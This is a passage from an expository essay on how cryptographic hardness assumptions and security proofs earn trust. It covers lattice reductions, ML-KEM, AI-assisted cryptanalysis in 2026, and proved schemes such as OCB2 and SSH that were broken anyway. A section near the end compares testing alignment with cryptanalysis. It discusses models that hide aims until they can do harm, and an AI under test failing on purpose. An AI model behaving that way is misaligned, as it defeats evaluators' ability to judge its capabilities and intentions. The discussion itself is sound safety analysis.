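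4. Do this m times and put the columns side by side. The result is a matrix A that is almost exactly uniformly random, whatever L was. Give it to the SIS program.
5. The program returns a short z with A z ≡ 0 (mod q). Add up the corners of the m cells, with the entries of z as weights. The corner of cell a is (a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ)/q, so in the sum each basis vector has an entry of A z, divided by q, as its coefficient. Those entries are multiples of q, so the coefficients are whole numbers and the sum is a lattice vector.
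6. Each yᵢ equals its cell's corner, plus a small offset rᵢ inside the cell, plus a lattice vector. So the sum of the vectors zᵢ(yᵢ − rᵢ) is a lattice vector too. It is short, because the zᵢ are small numbers, the yᵢ are short, and the cells are small.

If the starting basis vectors are long, the new vector is much shorter. After enough runs, we have a full set of shorter independent vectors. We can turn these into a new basis and repeat the process with smaller cells. The improvement stops when the vectors are within a certain factor of the shortest possible.

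The program cannot ensure that its z always makes the final sum zero, because it receives only the cells, and many different choices of the yᵢ would have landed in the same ones. Similarly, the root-finder in Rabin's proof received only the square, not the root that had been chosen.

The matrix looks the same whichever lattice was used to produce it, so no lattice can be a hard case for the program. Ajtai's approximation factor was a large fixed power of n, which Micciancio and Regev reduced to roughly n, ignoring logarithms.

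### Regev's reduction and the quantum computer

*On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* (Regev, 2005) gave a reduction for LWE that uses the *dual* lattice L*, the set of points w for which ⟨v, w⟩ is a whole number for every v in L. The reduction alternates between a classical step, which uses the LWE solver, and a quantum step.

1. Begin with many random vectors v from L, drawn from a very wide bell curve. Long vectors like these are easy to produce for any lattice.
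2. Take a point x that lies close to some unknown point w of L*. The aim is to find w.
3. For each v, write down its coefficients in the basis of L, modulo q. Call this list a. It is almost uniformly random because the bell curve is wide. Then compute b = ⟨v, x⟩ modulo q.
4. If x were exactly w, b would equal ⟨a, s⟩ modulo q, where s is the list of w's own coefficients modulo q. Because x is slightly off, b contains a small error, ⟨v, x − w⟩. So a and b form an LWE equation with secret s. (Regev adds a little extra noise to give the errors the right distribution.)
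5. The LWE solver returns s. This gives w only modulo q, but repeating the step on a rescaled point gives the rest.
6. A quantum computer uses this ability to find w to produce new random vectors from L, drawn from a *narrower* bell curve. Go back to step 2 with these shorter vectors.

Step 6 seems to have no equivalent on an ordinary computer. To produce a point near L*, an ordinary program has to choose a w and add an offset, so the solver only returns the w that the program chose. A quantum computer can make use of that answer. It prepares a superposition (a single state that combines many possibilities) of pairs consisting of w and w + offset, and then has to erase w without disturbing the rest. It can do this because the solver recomputes w from w + offset. A Fourier transform then turns what remains into short vectors of L.

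The approximation factor is about n/α, where α is the size of the errors relative to q, and the errors must be wider than 2√n. In Regev's encryption scheme, α is about 1/√n, so the factor is roughly n^1.5. Larger errors increase α and reduce the factor, so the hardness of LWE rests on a harder lattice problem. However, the receiver cannot decrypt if the errors are too large.

Even a classical algorithm for LWE would therefore give only a quantum algorithm for lattice problems. To rely on the theorem, one has to assume that lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers. Designers of post-quantum encryption need that assumption anyway, but it is stronger than Ajtai's.

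Chris Peikert removed the quantum step in 2009. His reduction chooses a lattice point, adds noise, and checks whether the solver recovers the original point. The solver does so if the lattice has no short vectors, because only one lattice point is near enough. If there is a short vector, two neighbouring lattice points could have produced the same noisy point, so the solver sometimes returns the wrong one. Counting the wrong answers therefore solves GapSVP. Peikert's theorem does not cover SIVP, and for the standard form of GapSVP it needs q to be exponentially large. In 2013 Brakerski, Langlois and colleagues proved a version for moderate q, but it bases the hardness of LWE in dimension n on lattice problems in dimension only about √n. For n = 1,024 that is about 32, and a home computer can find the shortest vector in a lattice of that dimension.

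In April 2024, Chen (2024), in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, announced a fast quantum algorithm for LWE with certain error sizes. By Regev's reduction, it would also have solved GapSVP and SIVP in every lattice to within a factor of about n^4.5, a problem for which nobody had even a subexponential quantum algorithm. Eight days later, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a bug in the ninth step, which Chen could not fix. When the claim first appeared, Schneier (2024), in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, wrote that he was not at all surprised, because people had not analysed lattice schemes nearly enough to be confident in them.

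### What the theorems are worth at real key sizes

The theorems do not show that breaking lattice encryption is NP-hard. If they did, its security would rest on something close to P ≠ NP. Finding the exact shortest vector in a lattice is NP-hard (under randomised reductions), but the theorems concern finding vectors within a factor of n or more of the shortest. Dorit Aharonov and Regev showed that once the factor reaches about √n, there are short, checkable proofs both that a lattice has a short vector and that it has none. If a problem of this kind were NP-hard, every problem in NP would have short proofs for both answers, which most complexity theorists doubt. So, as with factoring, the evidence that these lattice problems are hard is that attempts to solve them efficiently have failed.

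The reductions are also very loose. Theorists are satisfied if the loss is a fixed power of n. But when n is 1,024, or 2^10, each factor of n removes ten bits from the guarantee, so a loss of n^13 eliminates a 128-bit guarantee. In *Another look at tightness II*, Chatterjee, Koblitz, Menezes and Sarkar calculated the loss in Regev's reduction and found it so large that the theorem guarantees nothing for keys of practical size. Koblitz, Samajder and colleagues (2022) did the same for a version of LWE with algebraic structure and found another enormous loss. They also found that the full approximation factor was so large that the worst-case problem was probably not hard at the proposed key sizes.

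As with full-domain hash, a loose proof is not an attack, but the gap between theorem and practice did matter for one lattice scheme. In 1997 Ajtai and Cynthia Dwork published the first public-key encryption scheme with a proof that random keys are as hard to break as the worst case of a lattice problem. A year later Phong Nguyen and Jacques Stern described an attack that recovers the private key. Their experiments suggested that the scheme would be safe only with keys too large to use. They found no mistake in the proof, but at practical sizes the underlying lattice problem was so easy that the proof gave no assurance of security. They also proved a sort of converse, which implies that breaking the scheme is very unlikely to be NP-hard.

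In a 2009 survey, *Lattice-based Cryptography*, Micciancio and Regev gave a more modest defence of the theorems. They argued that if a scheme has a worst-case proof, attacks on it are likely to work only for small parameters, so the design has no fundamental flaw. They acknowledged that in practice people often choose parameters based on the best known attacks, because the proofs lead to choices that seem overly conservative.

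This seems right to me as far as random instances go.

The lattice encryption scheme that Goldreich, Goldwasser and Halevi proposed in 1997 had no such proof, and in 1999 Nguyen found that its way of adding errors leaked part of every message and left attackers with a much easier problem than the general one. A designer who fills a matrix with uniformly random numbers and adds errors of the size Regev's theorem requires cannot make that kind of mistake, because if such instances were easy at all large sizes, the underlying lattice problem would be easy for every lattice.

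This makes lattices a mixed example for the argument from cryptography. Asking about the worst case led theorists to a good way to generate hard problems, long before anyone needed one. But engineers did not get key sizes from the theory.

### How ML-KEM uses the theory

ML-KEM is the main post-quantum standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for letting two computers agree on a secret key. Most web servers and browsers support it, and the messaging services Signal and iMessage use it in their protocols (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

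Plain LWE needs a large matrix of independent random numbers, which makes keys large and arithmetic slow. ML-KEM uses a structured version, Module-LWE, which divides the matrix into 256-by-256 blocks. The first column of each block is random, and each later column is the previous one shifted down by one place, with a change of sign for the number that wraps around. So 256 random numbers determine all 65,536 entries in a block. Algebraically, each block represents a polynomial, and the arithmetic takes place modulo q = 3,329 and modulo X^256 + 1. 256 is the *degree*, n, and the number of blocks along each side of the matrix is the *rank*, k.

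| Version | Rank k | Total dimension (256 × k) | Errors in the key | Public key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ML-KEM-512 | 2 | 512 | −3 to 3 | 800 bytes |
| ML-KEM-768 | 3 | 768 | −2 to 2 | 1,184 bytes |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 4 | 1,024 | −2 to 2 | 1,568 bytes |

FrodoKEM is a scheme without this structure. The version that aims at the same security level as ML-KEM-768 has a public key of 15,632 bytes, about 13 times as long as ML-KEM-768's.

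Adeline Langlois and Damien Stehlé also proved a worst-case theorem for Module-LWE, but its worst case covers only *module lattices*, the ones with this kind of structure. If lattice problems were easy on all module lattices, the theorem would still be true but useless. The errors in ML-KEM are also much smaller than Regev's theorem for plain LWE would require, which in dimension 512 is a width of more than 45.

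The designers therefore chose the parameters by estimating how much computation the best known attacks would need. Those attacks search for an unusually short vector in a lattice built from the public key, improving the basis by repeatedly solving SVP in smaller blocks. The estimate depends on how large the blocks must be for the attack to succeed. According to Ryan, the most practical attacks essentially treat a structured lattice as a generic one. The security of ML-KEM thus depends partly on nobody finding a better attack that exploits the algebraic structure.

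### Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results that an unreleased research version of its model Claude discovered. One of the papers contains a quantum algorithm that does exploit the structure.

The exact bound is in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, is a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, and Anthropic had shown several of them the results two weeks before. For module lattices of rank k and degree n, where n is a power of two, the running time is about

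n^(poly(k) · log n),

where poly(k) is some fixed polynomial in the rank. For any fixed rank, this is n^(O(log n)), which computer scientists call *quasi-polynomial*. It grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential. The best earlier algorithms for these problems took exponential time, according to Huxiu's *人类最强加密防线被破解？* (2026), a long account on a Chinese technology news site.

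Earlier quantum attacks on LWE had made little progress. One approach, also by Regev, turns LWE into the *dihedral coset problem*, which has a subexponential quantum algorithm. But Bai, Jangir and colleagues point out in *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem* that the translation makes the numbers so large, about 2^(n²), that the result is no better than a classical attack.

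According to Huxiu, Anthropic's algorithm instead splits a module lattice into a chain of layers, from densest to sparsest, using a method related to one from algebraic geometry. The secret and errors of a Module-LWE instance are short, so they lie in the densest layer, and finding that layer amounts to solving the instance. A quantum computer draws samples from the dual lattice, an ordinary program uses them to reconstruct the layers one at a time, and a fast check confirms the answer. The algorithm approximates SVP and SIVP in module lattices of small rank, and it solves random Module-LWE if the secret and errors are short and q meets certain conditions.

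This is a weakness in the whole family of lattices, not in how designers pick a random member. Langlois and Stehlé's theorem cannot rule out such a weakness because it assumes that module lattices are hard in the worst case. For the problems the algorithm covers, that assumption now fails against a quantum attacker at fixed rank as n grows.

The new algorithm has little effect on ML-KEM at the sizes actually used. ML-KEM's designers keep n at 256 and increase security by raising k, and the number of operations the algorithm needs grows exponentially in a polynomial of k. CIRG estimated, on assumptions that favour the attacker, that breaking ML-KEM-512 this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Older attacks need vastly fewer operations and are already infeasible.

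The formula alone would have given a very misleading estimate. If the exponent were exactly log₂ n, with no constant and no dependence on k, then n = 256 would give 256^8, or 2^64, operations, which is within reach of ordinary computers today. The formula is useful for comparing different values of n. Under the same simplified assumption, doubling n would raise the number of operations only from 2^64 to 2^81, whereas it would square an exponential number of operations. CIRG described the finding in similar terms, saying that if someone scaled the standards up by increasing n, their security against quantum attackers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed.

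The quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson at first reacted more strongly, writing in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), before the paper came out, that people could no longer consider the structured problems hard for quantum computers, though the attack was no imminent danger. When NIST chose these schemes, he had asked why it did not accept larger keys in exchange for less structure, and he never got an answer that fully made sense to him. In a later update, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, he added that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve the algorithm's dependence on the rank. CIRG expects improvements to the attack in the near future, and considers it an open question whether they will make real systems easier to break.

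The other three papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. Ajtai's and Regev's theorems are usually stated for GapSVP and SIVP. One of the new papers adds the approximate search version of SVP, where the task is to produce a short vector rather than just estimate its length. An SIS solver would make this possible on an ordinary computer, and an LWE solver would make it possible on a quantum computer. Another paper proves that SIVP and LWE are equivalent for quantum computers when the errors are small, so the reduction works in both directions. The last constructs public-key encryption from the hardness of approximating GapSVP within a factor of about n. Its proof has no quantum step, continuing work that Peikert began. Anthropic also reported finding no better quantum attack on mainstream unstructured schemes, and no better ordinary attack on mainstream lattice schemes, structured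 or unstructured. CIRG counts all this as meaningful evidence for the unstructured schemes.

The proofs are more reliable than Chen's was. AI models wrote formal versions of all 132 main theorems in the four papers, and the proof checker Lean verified them, so a faulty step like the one in Chen's algorithm would not have passed. Huxiu reports that Anthropic leaves readers to judge whether the formal statements mean the same as the text of the papers. Wei Dai's worry about wrong definitions applies here on a small scale, though many specialists can compare the formal statements with the text.

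Structured lattices had other setbacks in 2026. CIRG mentions separate attacks that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. These attacks use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long a basic logic problem must take in the worst case. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an attack that halves the effective key size of HAWK, a signature scheme that also uses structured lattices. According to the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) released on 5 December, the unpublished weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in other cryptography are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

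Ryan recommends that people who already use ML-KEM do nothing for now, because hurriedly changing keys or algorithms is more likely to expose data than the new attack is. CIRG advises new users to choose the highest security level that is practical for them, which for ML-KEM means rank 4, and to combine it with a scheme based on different mathematics. It also wants NIST to standardise a wider range of designs, even if some are less efficient. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that NIST has already chosen one backup that does not use lattices, HQC.

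## How hardness assumptions earn trust

Security proofs for lattice schemes, like Rabin's proof based on factoring, assume that a particular problem is hard. Cryptographers believe this only because attempts to solve the problem efficiently have failed. Cryptography therefore has an experimental side, cryptanalysis, in which researchers try to break schemes or solve the problems behind them.

A failed attack is good evidence only if the attackers would probably have succeeded had there been a weakness. Suppose we start out thinking that a new scheme has a one-in-three chance of a serious weakness. A group of researchers who would find such a weakness 90% of the time look for one and find nothing. The chance that the scheme is weak is now

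(1/3 × 0.1) / (1/3 × 0.1 + 2/3) ≈ 5%.

If the researchers would have found a weakness only 30% of the time, the chance that the scheme has one is still 26%. In both cases, an outsider sees a scheme with no known attack.

Cryptographers therefore try to make it likely that somebody will find any weakness. They publish the whole design so that anyone can attack it. Many people do so independently, partly because breaking a famous scheme earns the attacker a reputation. A successful attacker can usually show a result that others can check quickly, such as the factors of n or a forged signature. Ideally, all this happens before anyone relies on the scheme, so a break harms no one.

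### Knapsacks and factoring challenges

Merkle and Hellman's knapsack scheme lasted four years. Its private key is a list in which each number is larger than the sum of those before it, such as 2, 3, 7, 14. The owner can easily find which of these numbers add up to a given total by working down from the largest. To disguise the list, the owner multiplies each number by a secret multiplier and keeps the remainder after dividing by a secret modulus. With multiplier 10 and modulus 31, the public list is 20, 30, 8, 16. A sender encrypts the bits 1011 by adding the first, third and fourth numbers, which gives 44. The owner multiplies 44 by 28, which undoes multiplication by 10 modulo 31, and gets 23. In the private list, 23 can only be 14 + 7 + 2, so the bits were 1011.

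Merkle offered $100 to anyone who could break the basic Merkle-Hellman knapsack cryptosystem, and Shamir won it in 1982. Shamir realised that an attacker can use any multiplier and modulus that turn the public list into an easy one, not just the owner's, and he found a fast way to compute such a pair. Merkle then offered $1,000 for a break of a stronger version that repeats the disguise several times. Ernest Brickell won it in 1984 by breaking a version with 40 repetitions in about an hour on a Cray-1 supercomputer.

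The assumption that factoring is hard has held up much better, although people were badly wrong about how long particular numbers would take to factor. In 1977 *Scientific American* printed a message encrypted with a 129-digit RSA number and offered $100 to anyone who could decrypt it. Ronald Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. In 1994 about 600 volunteers factored the number in eight months, using faster computers and better algorithms than existed in 1977.

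RSA Laboratories had by then published a list of challenge numbers of increasing length. Researchers factored the 250-digit number in 2020, using the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core. RSA keys in ordinary use have at least 617 digits. A series of challenges like this shows how fast attackers are improving, so users can move to longer keys in time, but it gives no warning of a new kind of attack.

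### NIST's post-quantum competition

In 2017 NIST posted 69 complete entries for its post-quantum standards, and researchers began attacking them. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, counted 20 (29%) that cryptanalysts had broken by the end of the first round. The count was conservative because an entry was "broken" only if someone had publicly shown that its smallest proposed version was easier to attack than AES with a 128-bit key, and doubtful cases counted as unbroken. Earlier work on 15 entries in the competition that produced AES had suggested a similar rate, with about a third broken within a year.

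The surviving entries looked more secure than they were. Bernstein pointed out that a selection committee that drops every scheme with a known break has a perfect record on the day it chooses, even if some of the remaining schemes are weak. Those weaknesses show up only over the following years. By late 2023, the known failure rate was strikingly high even among the entries NIST had kept for its second round.

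Specialists sometimes cannot say exactly how well a scheme resists even known attacks. Kyber's designers estimated that the best known attack on the smallest version of their scheme, which became ML-KEM, would take 2^151 basic operations, above NIST's minimum of about 2^143. But they said the estimate could be off by a factor of up to 2^16 in either direction. At the low end, 2^135, Kyber would miss the minimum, though that is still far more operations than anyone can perform.

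Bernstein (2024) could think of many more failures among algorithms chosen without a competition, but found surprisingly little systematic research on the risks of different selection methods.

### Rainbow and SIKE

Two entries advanced far before researchers broke them. Rainbow, a signature scheme based on systems of quadratic equations, was one of seven finalists. In February 2022 Ward Beullens published an attack that recovered a private key for Rainbow's smallest version in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. Larger keys would have resisted the attack but made Rainbow less efficient.

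SIKE was an encryption scheme based on maps between elliptic curves. In July 2022 NIST advanced it to a fourth round of study, and a few weeks later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru recovered a key for its smallest version in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. The largest version took less than a day, so longer keys did not solve the problem. Microsoft had offered $50,000 for breaking a deliberately small SIKE key, and the attack broke it in minutes.

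The attack on SIKE used extra information in its public keys, so other schemes based on such maps may still be secure. The attack relied mainly on a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, well before anyone proposed SIKE's design. Presumably too few people knew both the theorem and the cryptography well enough to connect them. In terms of the calculation above, the researchers who had studied SIKE for years were less likely to find the weakness than one would expect from their number.

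Cryptanalysts found the flaws in both schemes during the competition, before NIST could standardise either. But an earlier European project had recommended the signature scheme SFLASH in 2003, four years before cryptanalysts showed how to forge a signature on any message in about a second, after a few minutes of preparation.

### AI models as cryptanalysts

There are few human cryptanalysts. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) estimated from the number of papers posted in 2025 that cryptography has a few thousand active researchers, with perhaps a few hundred in any one branch of post-quantum work. AI models can add a great deal of labour, and cryptanalysis suits the way companies train them because a program can check whether an attack has recovered the key.

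In July 2026 Anthropic announced two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. One was against the signature scheme HAWK, which had survived two years of expert review in a later NIST competition. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, and the researcher who supervised it was not an expert on lattices. The attack reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover a key for HAWK-256, a small version, from 2^64 to 2^38. The Hacker News (2026) put the running time at about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

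The other attack was on a weakened form of AES with 7 of its usual 10 rounds of scrambling. It was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack but still far from practical, because it requires the encryptions of 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker. Claude had ended its early runs by saying that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied block cipher in existence, and the supervising researcher had to keep telling it to look for something new. People may also give up early on a famous cipher, and if they do, its long record of withstanding attacks partly reflects attacks that nobody tried.

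The HAWK result was also easier to check than the AES one, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key. The AES attack can't be run, so two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month making sure that the method, which Claude had found in a week, was correct.

The cryptographer Matthew Green discussed both attacks in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026). He was less worried about ciphers like AES, which are messy by design, than about public-key schemes, which depend on a handful of neatly structured problems. He thought too few people had studied even the older schemes, such as RSA, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remained. The HAWK attack applied known tools more thoroughly and used no fundamentally new mathematics.

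Green nonetheless thought the timing was nearly ideal. The world was already replacing its public-key cryptography, so AI could test the new schemes before everyone depended on them. Schemes that survived would deserve more trust. But if AI undermined all the known hard problems, or if secure public-key encryption turned out to be impossible, there would be nothing to switch to.

A month later, researchers published an attack on McEliece, a code-based encryption scheme that had resisted cryptanalysis for nearly 50 years. AI Frontiers reports that preliminary estimates put the computation needed to find a key below NIST's security threshold, and that the researchers acknowledged help from AI.

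### The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the White House's cyber office, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint statement, which NSA published. They said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography, but wanted government and industry to upgrade quickly. The same day, NSA told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum schemes. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that an executive order had already brought the federal deadline forward from 2035 to 2030.

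NIST (2026) said the next day that it had assessed the research Anthropic had reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. NIST seems to be referring to the published lattice papers, not the private disclosures.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. According to the companies, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

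Outsiders have tried to work out the rest, but none of their claims are confirmed. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed on the findings and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026). Elliptic-curve schemes rely on a different problem from factoring and protect much of the web. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects other clues. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from NSA's guidance that there may be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve, P-256, was broken, but warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They may apply it to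 an attack that takes less computation than it should but is still impossible to carry out.

Some people responded by asking whether such research should slow down. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argued that it should not, because slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making mathematical discoveries, which will not stay within one country or a few companies. She does support delaying the disclosure of dangerous findings while people fix the affected systems. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on that.

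### Did the system fail or work?

These events can look like a failure of the whole approach. If the reports about elliptic curves are right, a problem that cryptographers began using in the 1980s had a weakness that four decades of public study missed. People grew more confident with each year that passed without a published attack, when they should have asked how likely anyone was to find one. The public record also omits attacks that people found and kept secret. As Soghoian notes, only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew about the weakness.

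But cryptographers never claimed that these problems were certain to be hard, and they had replacements ready. NIST (2024) published its first three post-quantum standards more than two years before the disclosures. The companies that found the weaknesses reported them to the government, and there is no public evidence that anyone has used them in an attack. Goldwasser thinks confidence in any cryptographic system should come from its ability to withstand scrutiny and change after new discoveries, not from an absence of attacks.

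The replacements were ready partly by luck. Cryptographers developed them because Peter Shor had shown in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor efficiently, not because they expected AI to find weaknesses that ordinary computers might exploit. Ten years earlier, users would have had no finished standard to switch to. Switching also takes 10 to 20 years, according to a NIST estimate cited by AI Frontiers, and a new algorithm cannot protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

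Both views seem partly right. Decades of failed attacks were weaker evidence than many people thought, especially against attackers more capable than any who had tried. Still, public testing and planned replacement have limited the damage so far. How misleading that evidence was depends on details that are still secret, such as whether attackers can find a key in an afternoon or only slightly weaken it.

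The secrecy may be sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking the attacks or learning much from the ones that failed. CIRG has asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. With that information, people could estimate how likely the models were to find a weakness, and therefore how much a failure to find one should raise confidence in a system.

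### What would count as a break in alignment

Cryptanalysts can show that a scheme is broken by publishing a program that anyone can run. Alignment researchers can sometimes provide a similar demonstration. If a developer claims that a model will never explain how to make a certain poison, a prompt that gets the explanation refutes the claim, and anyone with access to the model can try it. But worst-case researchers worry more about a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do serious harm, and they might have no such demonstration to show anyone before then.

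In his stories, Christiano tries to break alignment methods on paper. No program can check whether such a story is plausible, so in that respect the stories are more like the AES attack than the HAWK one. Without an exact definition of "plausible", experts might not be able to tell even after a month of checking.

One team could also train a model to have a hidden aim and publish the model, and other teams would use the method being tested to look for the aim. The first team knows the answer, so it can check results quickly, and it can make the task gradually harder, as RSA Laboratories did with longer numbers. But the hidden aims that people know how to plant may be unlike those that arise by accident, so a method could find every planted aim and still miss an accidental one. Merkle and Hellman had a similar problem, since the instances they knew how to make were easier than the general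 problem suggested.

Failed attacks would also be weaker evidence in alignment than in cryptography. Factoring is the same problem now as it was in 1977, so every failed attempt since then is still some evidence that it is hard. A new AI model is a new target, and tests of the previous model are informative only if the two are similar in the ways that matter. Cryptanalysts have good reasons to publish their best attacks, but if the possible attacker is the AI being tested, it may have a reason to fail on purpose. Its failures would then be weak evidence about what it could do.

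## When proved systems were broken anyway

Schemes with security proofs have also failed while their hardness assumptions held. The attacks on OCB2, SSH and WPA2 described below work even if the underlying cipher is perfect. The proof for OCB2 contained a mistake. The attack on SSH used a capability the threat model left out. The proof for WPA2 covered the messages two devices exchange, but not what the devices then do with the key.

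### A mistake in a proof

OCB2 uses a block cipher to keep a message private and reveal tampering. Rogaway published it with a security proof in 2004, and ISO included it in a standard in 2009. In 2018, Inoue and Minematsu showed in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* how to forge a message after seeing a single encryption. They noted that OCB2 had been studied extensively and was widely believed to be secure because of its proofs.

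Let E be the block cipher with the secret key. For each message the sender uses a new number N and computes L = E(N). The scheme hides block i with a mask, 2^i·L. The multiplication follows the rules of a finite field in which adding means ⊕, so 3 = 2 ⊕ 1 and 3·2L = 4L ⊕ 2L. In a message of m full blocks:

- Every block except the last becomes Cᵢ = E(Mᵢ ⊕ 2^i·L) ⊕ 2^i·L, with the mask applied before and after.
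- The last block becomes C_m = M_m ⊕ E(λ ⊕ 2^m·L), where λ is a code for the block's length. Here the mask is applied only before.
- The tag, which reveals tampering, is E(S ⊕ 3·2^m·L), where S combines all the message blocks with ⊕.

The proof treats both uses of the cipher as one component, and the theorem about that component holds only if nobody uses the same mask in both ways. An honest sender never does. But an attacker can submit a *shorter* message with the same N, so that its last block has the mask that a middle block had before. The attack goes like this:

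1. Get the encryption of two blocks, M₁ = λ and any M₂. This gives C₁ = E(λ ⊕ 2L) ⊕ 2L. It also gives M₂ ⊕ C₂, which equals E(λ ⊕ 4L).
2. Send the receiver the single block C₁ ⊕ λ, with the same N and with M₂ ⊕ C₂ as the tag.
3. The receiver computes E(λ ⊕ 2L), which is C₁ ⊕ 2L, and uses it to decrypt the block. The result is λ ⊕ 2L.
4. The correct tag for that message is E(λ ⊕ 2L ⊕ 3·2L) = E(λ ⊕ 4L). The attacker sent exactly this, so the receiver accepts the forgery.

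Inoue and Minematsu thought their attacks left OCB2's privacy intact. Within weeks Bertram Poettering found an attack on privacy, and Iwata's *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2* (2018) extended it to recover whole messages. Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying", but added that the newer OCB3 seemed safe and that Rogaway had been recommending it for years. A proof checker like Lean would probably have caught this mistake, because OCB2 did not meet the conditions stated in the component's theorem.

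The gap in the proof for OAEP turned out to be harmless. Bellare and Rogaway published it in 1994, and people believed their proof covered attackers who can get other messages decrypted, for any function that is easy to compute but hard to undo without a secret. In 2001 Victor Shoup found that it did not, and that no proof of the usual kind could work for all such functions. Eiichiro Fujisaki and colleagues soon used a special property of RSA to prove OAEP secure for that function, but their reduction was looser. People had relied on an unproved security claim for seven years, and they were lucky that it was true for RSA, the function they were using.

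### An attack outside the model

SSH is a protocol for logging in to distant computers. Its standard form used *CBC mode*, which combines each block with the previous encrypted block before encrypting it:

cᵢ = E(pᵢ ⊕ cᵢ₋₁).

Before encrypting the first block of a packet, SSH XORs it with the last encrypted block of the previous packet, which an eavesdropper has already seen. In February 2002 Wei Dai posted *An attack against SSH2 protocol*, which uses this to test guesses. Suppose an attacker suspects that an earlier block pᵢ was x, and can get SSH to encrypt a block of the attacker's choice in position j. The attacker chooses x ⊕ cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ cⱼ₋₁. SSH XORs this with cⱼ₋₁, which cancels the last term, so the result is E(x ⊕ cᵢ₋₁), which equals cᵢ exactly when the guess is right. SSH's packet format restricts what the attacker can choose, so Dai estimated that the attacker would have to wait for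 at least 2^16 packets on average.

Dai's attack prompted Bellare, Tadayoshi Kohno and Chanathip Namprempre to analyse SSH formally that year. They showed that the standard version failed a strict definition of security, proposed several small changes, and proved the changed versions secure even against attackers who can submit their own packets. One version kept CBC mode but gave every packet a fresh random starting block and random padding.

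*Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, 2009) described an attack that works against both the standard protocol and the obvious implementation of that repaired version. Every SSH packet begins with an encrypted 32-bit number giving its length. A server therefore has to decrypt the first block to know how much data to wait for, and can check for tampering only when all the data has arrived. The attacker copies an encrypted block from earlier in the connection and sends it as the start of a new packet. The server decrypts it and takes the first 32 bits as a length. The attacker then sends junk, one block at a time, until the server reports that the packet has failed its check. The amount of junk reveals the length, which is the first 32 bits of the decrypted block. The attacker XORs these with the matching bits of two known encrypted blocks to get 32 bits of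 the original message.

A server that accepted any length would reveal 32 bits every time. OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, rejected lengths above 2^18 bytes and lengths that did not fit a whole number of blocks. A copied block passes the first check with probability about 2^-14 (1 in 16,384), which reveals 14 bits because OpenSSH reacted differently to the two errors. It passes both checks, revealing all 32 bits, with probability about 2^-18 (1 in 262,144). A failed attempt ends the connection. But if a program keeps reconnecting and sending the same password, an attacker who picks the right moments needs at most 16,400 connections to get 32 bits of it. Against an unmodified server, Albrecht and his co-authors succeeded several times with the 14-bit attack, but never with the 32-bit one in the time they had.

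The 2002 theorem was still true. In its security game, decryption takes a complete packet and returns either a message or a single error symbol. The game has no length field, so an adversary can't deliver part of a packet and watch the server wait for the rest. The repaired version with random starting blocks was easier to attack in one respect, because the attacker could supply the starting block and always tell which of two suitably chosen messages someone had sent.

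Some of the other repairs, such as replacing CBC with counter mode, do resist the attack, but the 2002 proof did not establish this. Paterson and Watson (2010) wrote in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption* that the attacks had partially invalidated the earlier analysis, and they gave counter mode a new formal treatment to help close the gap.

### What devices do with a key

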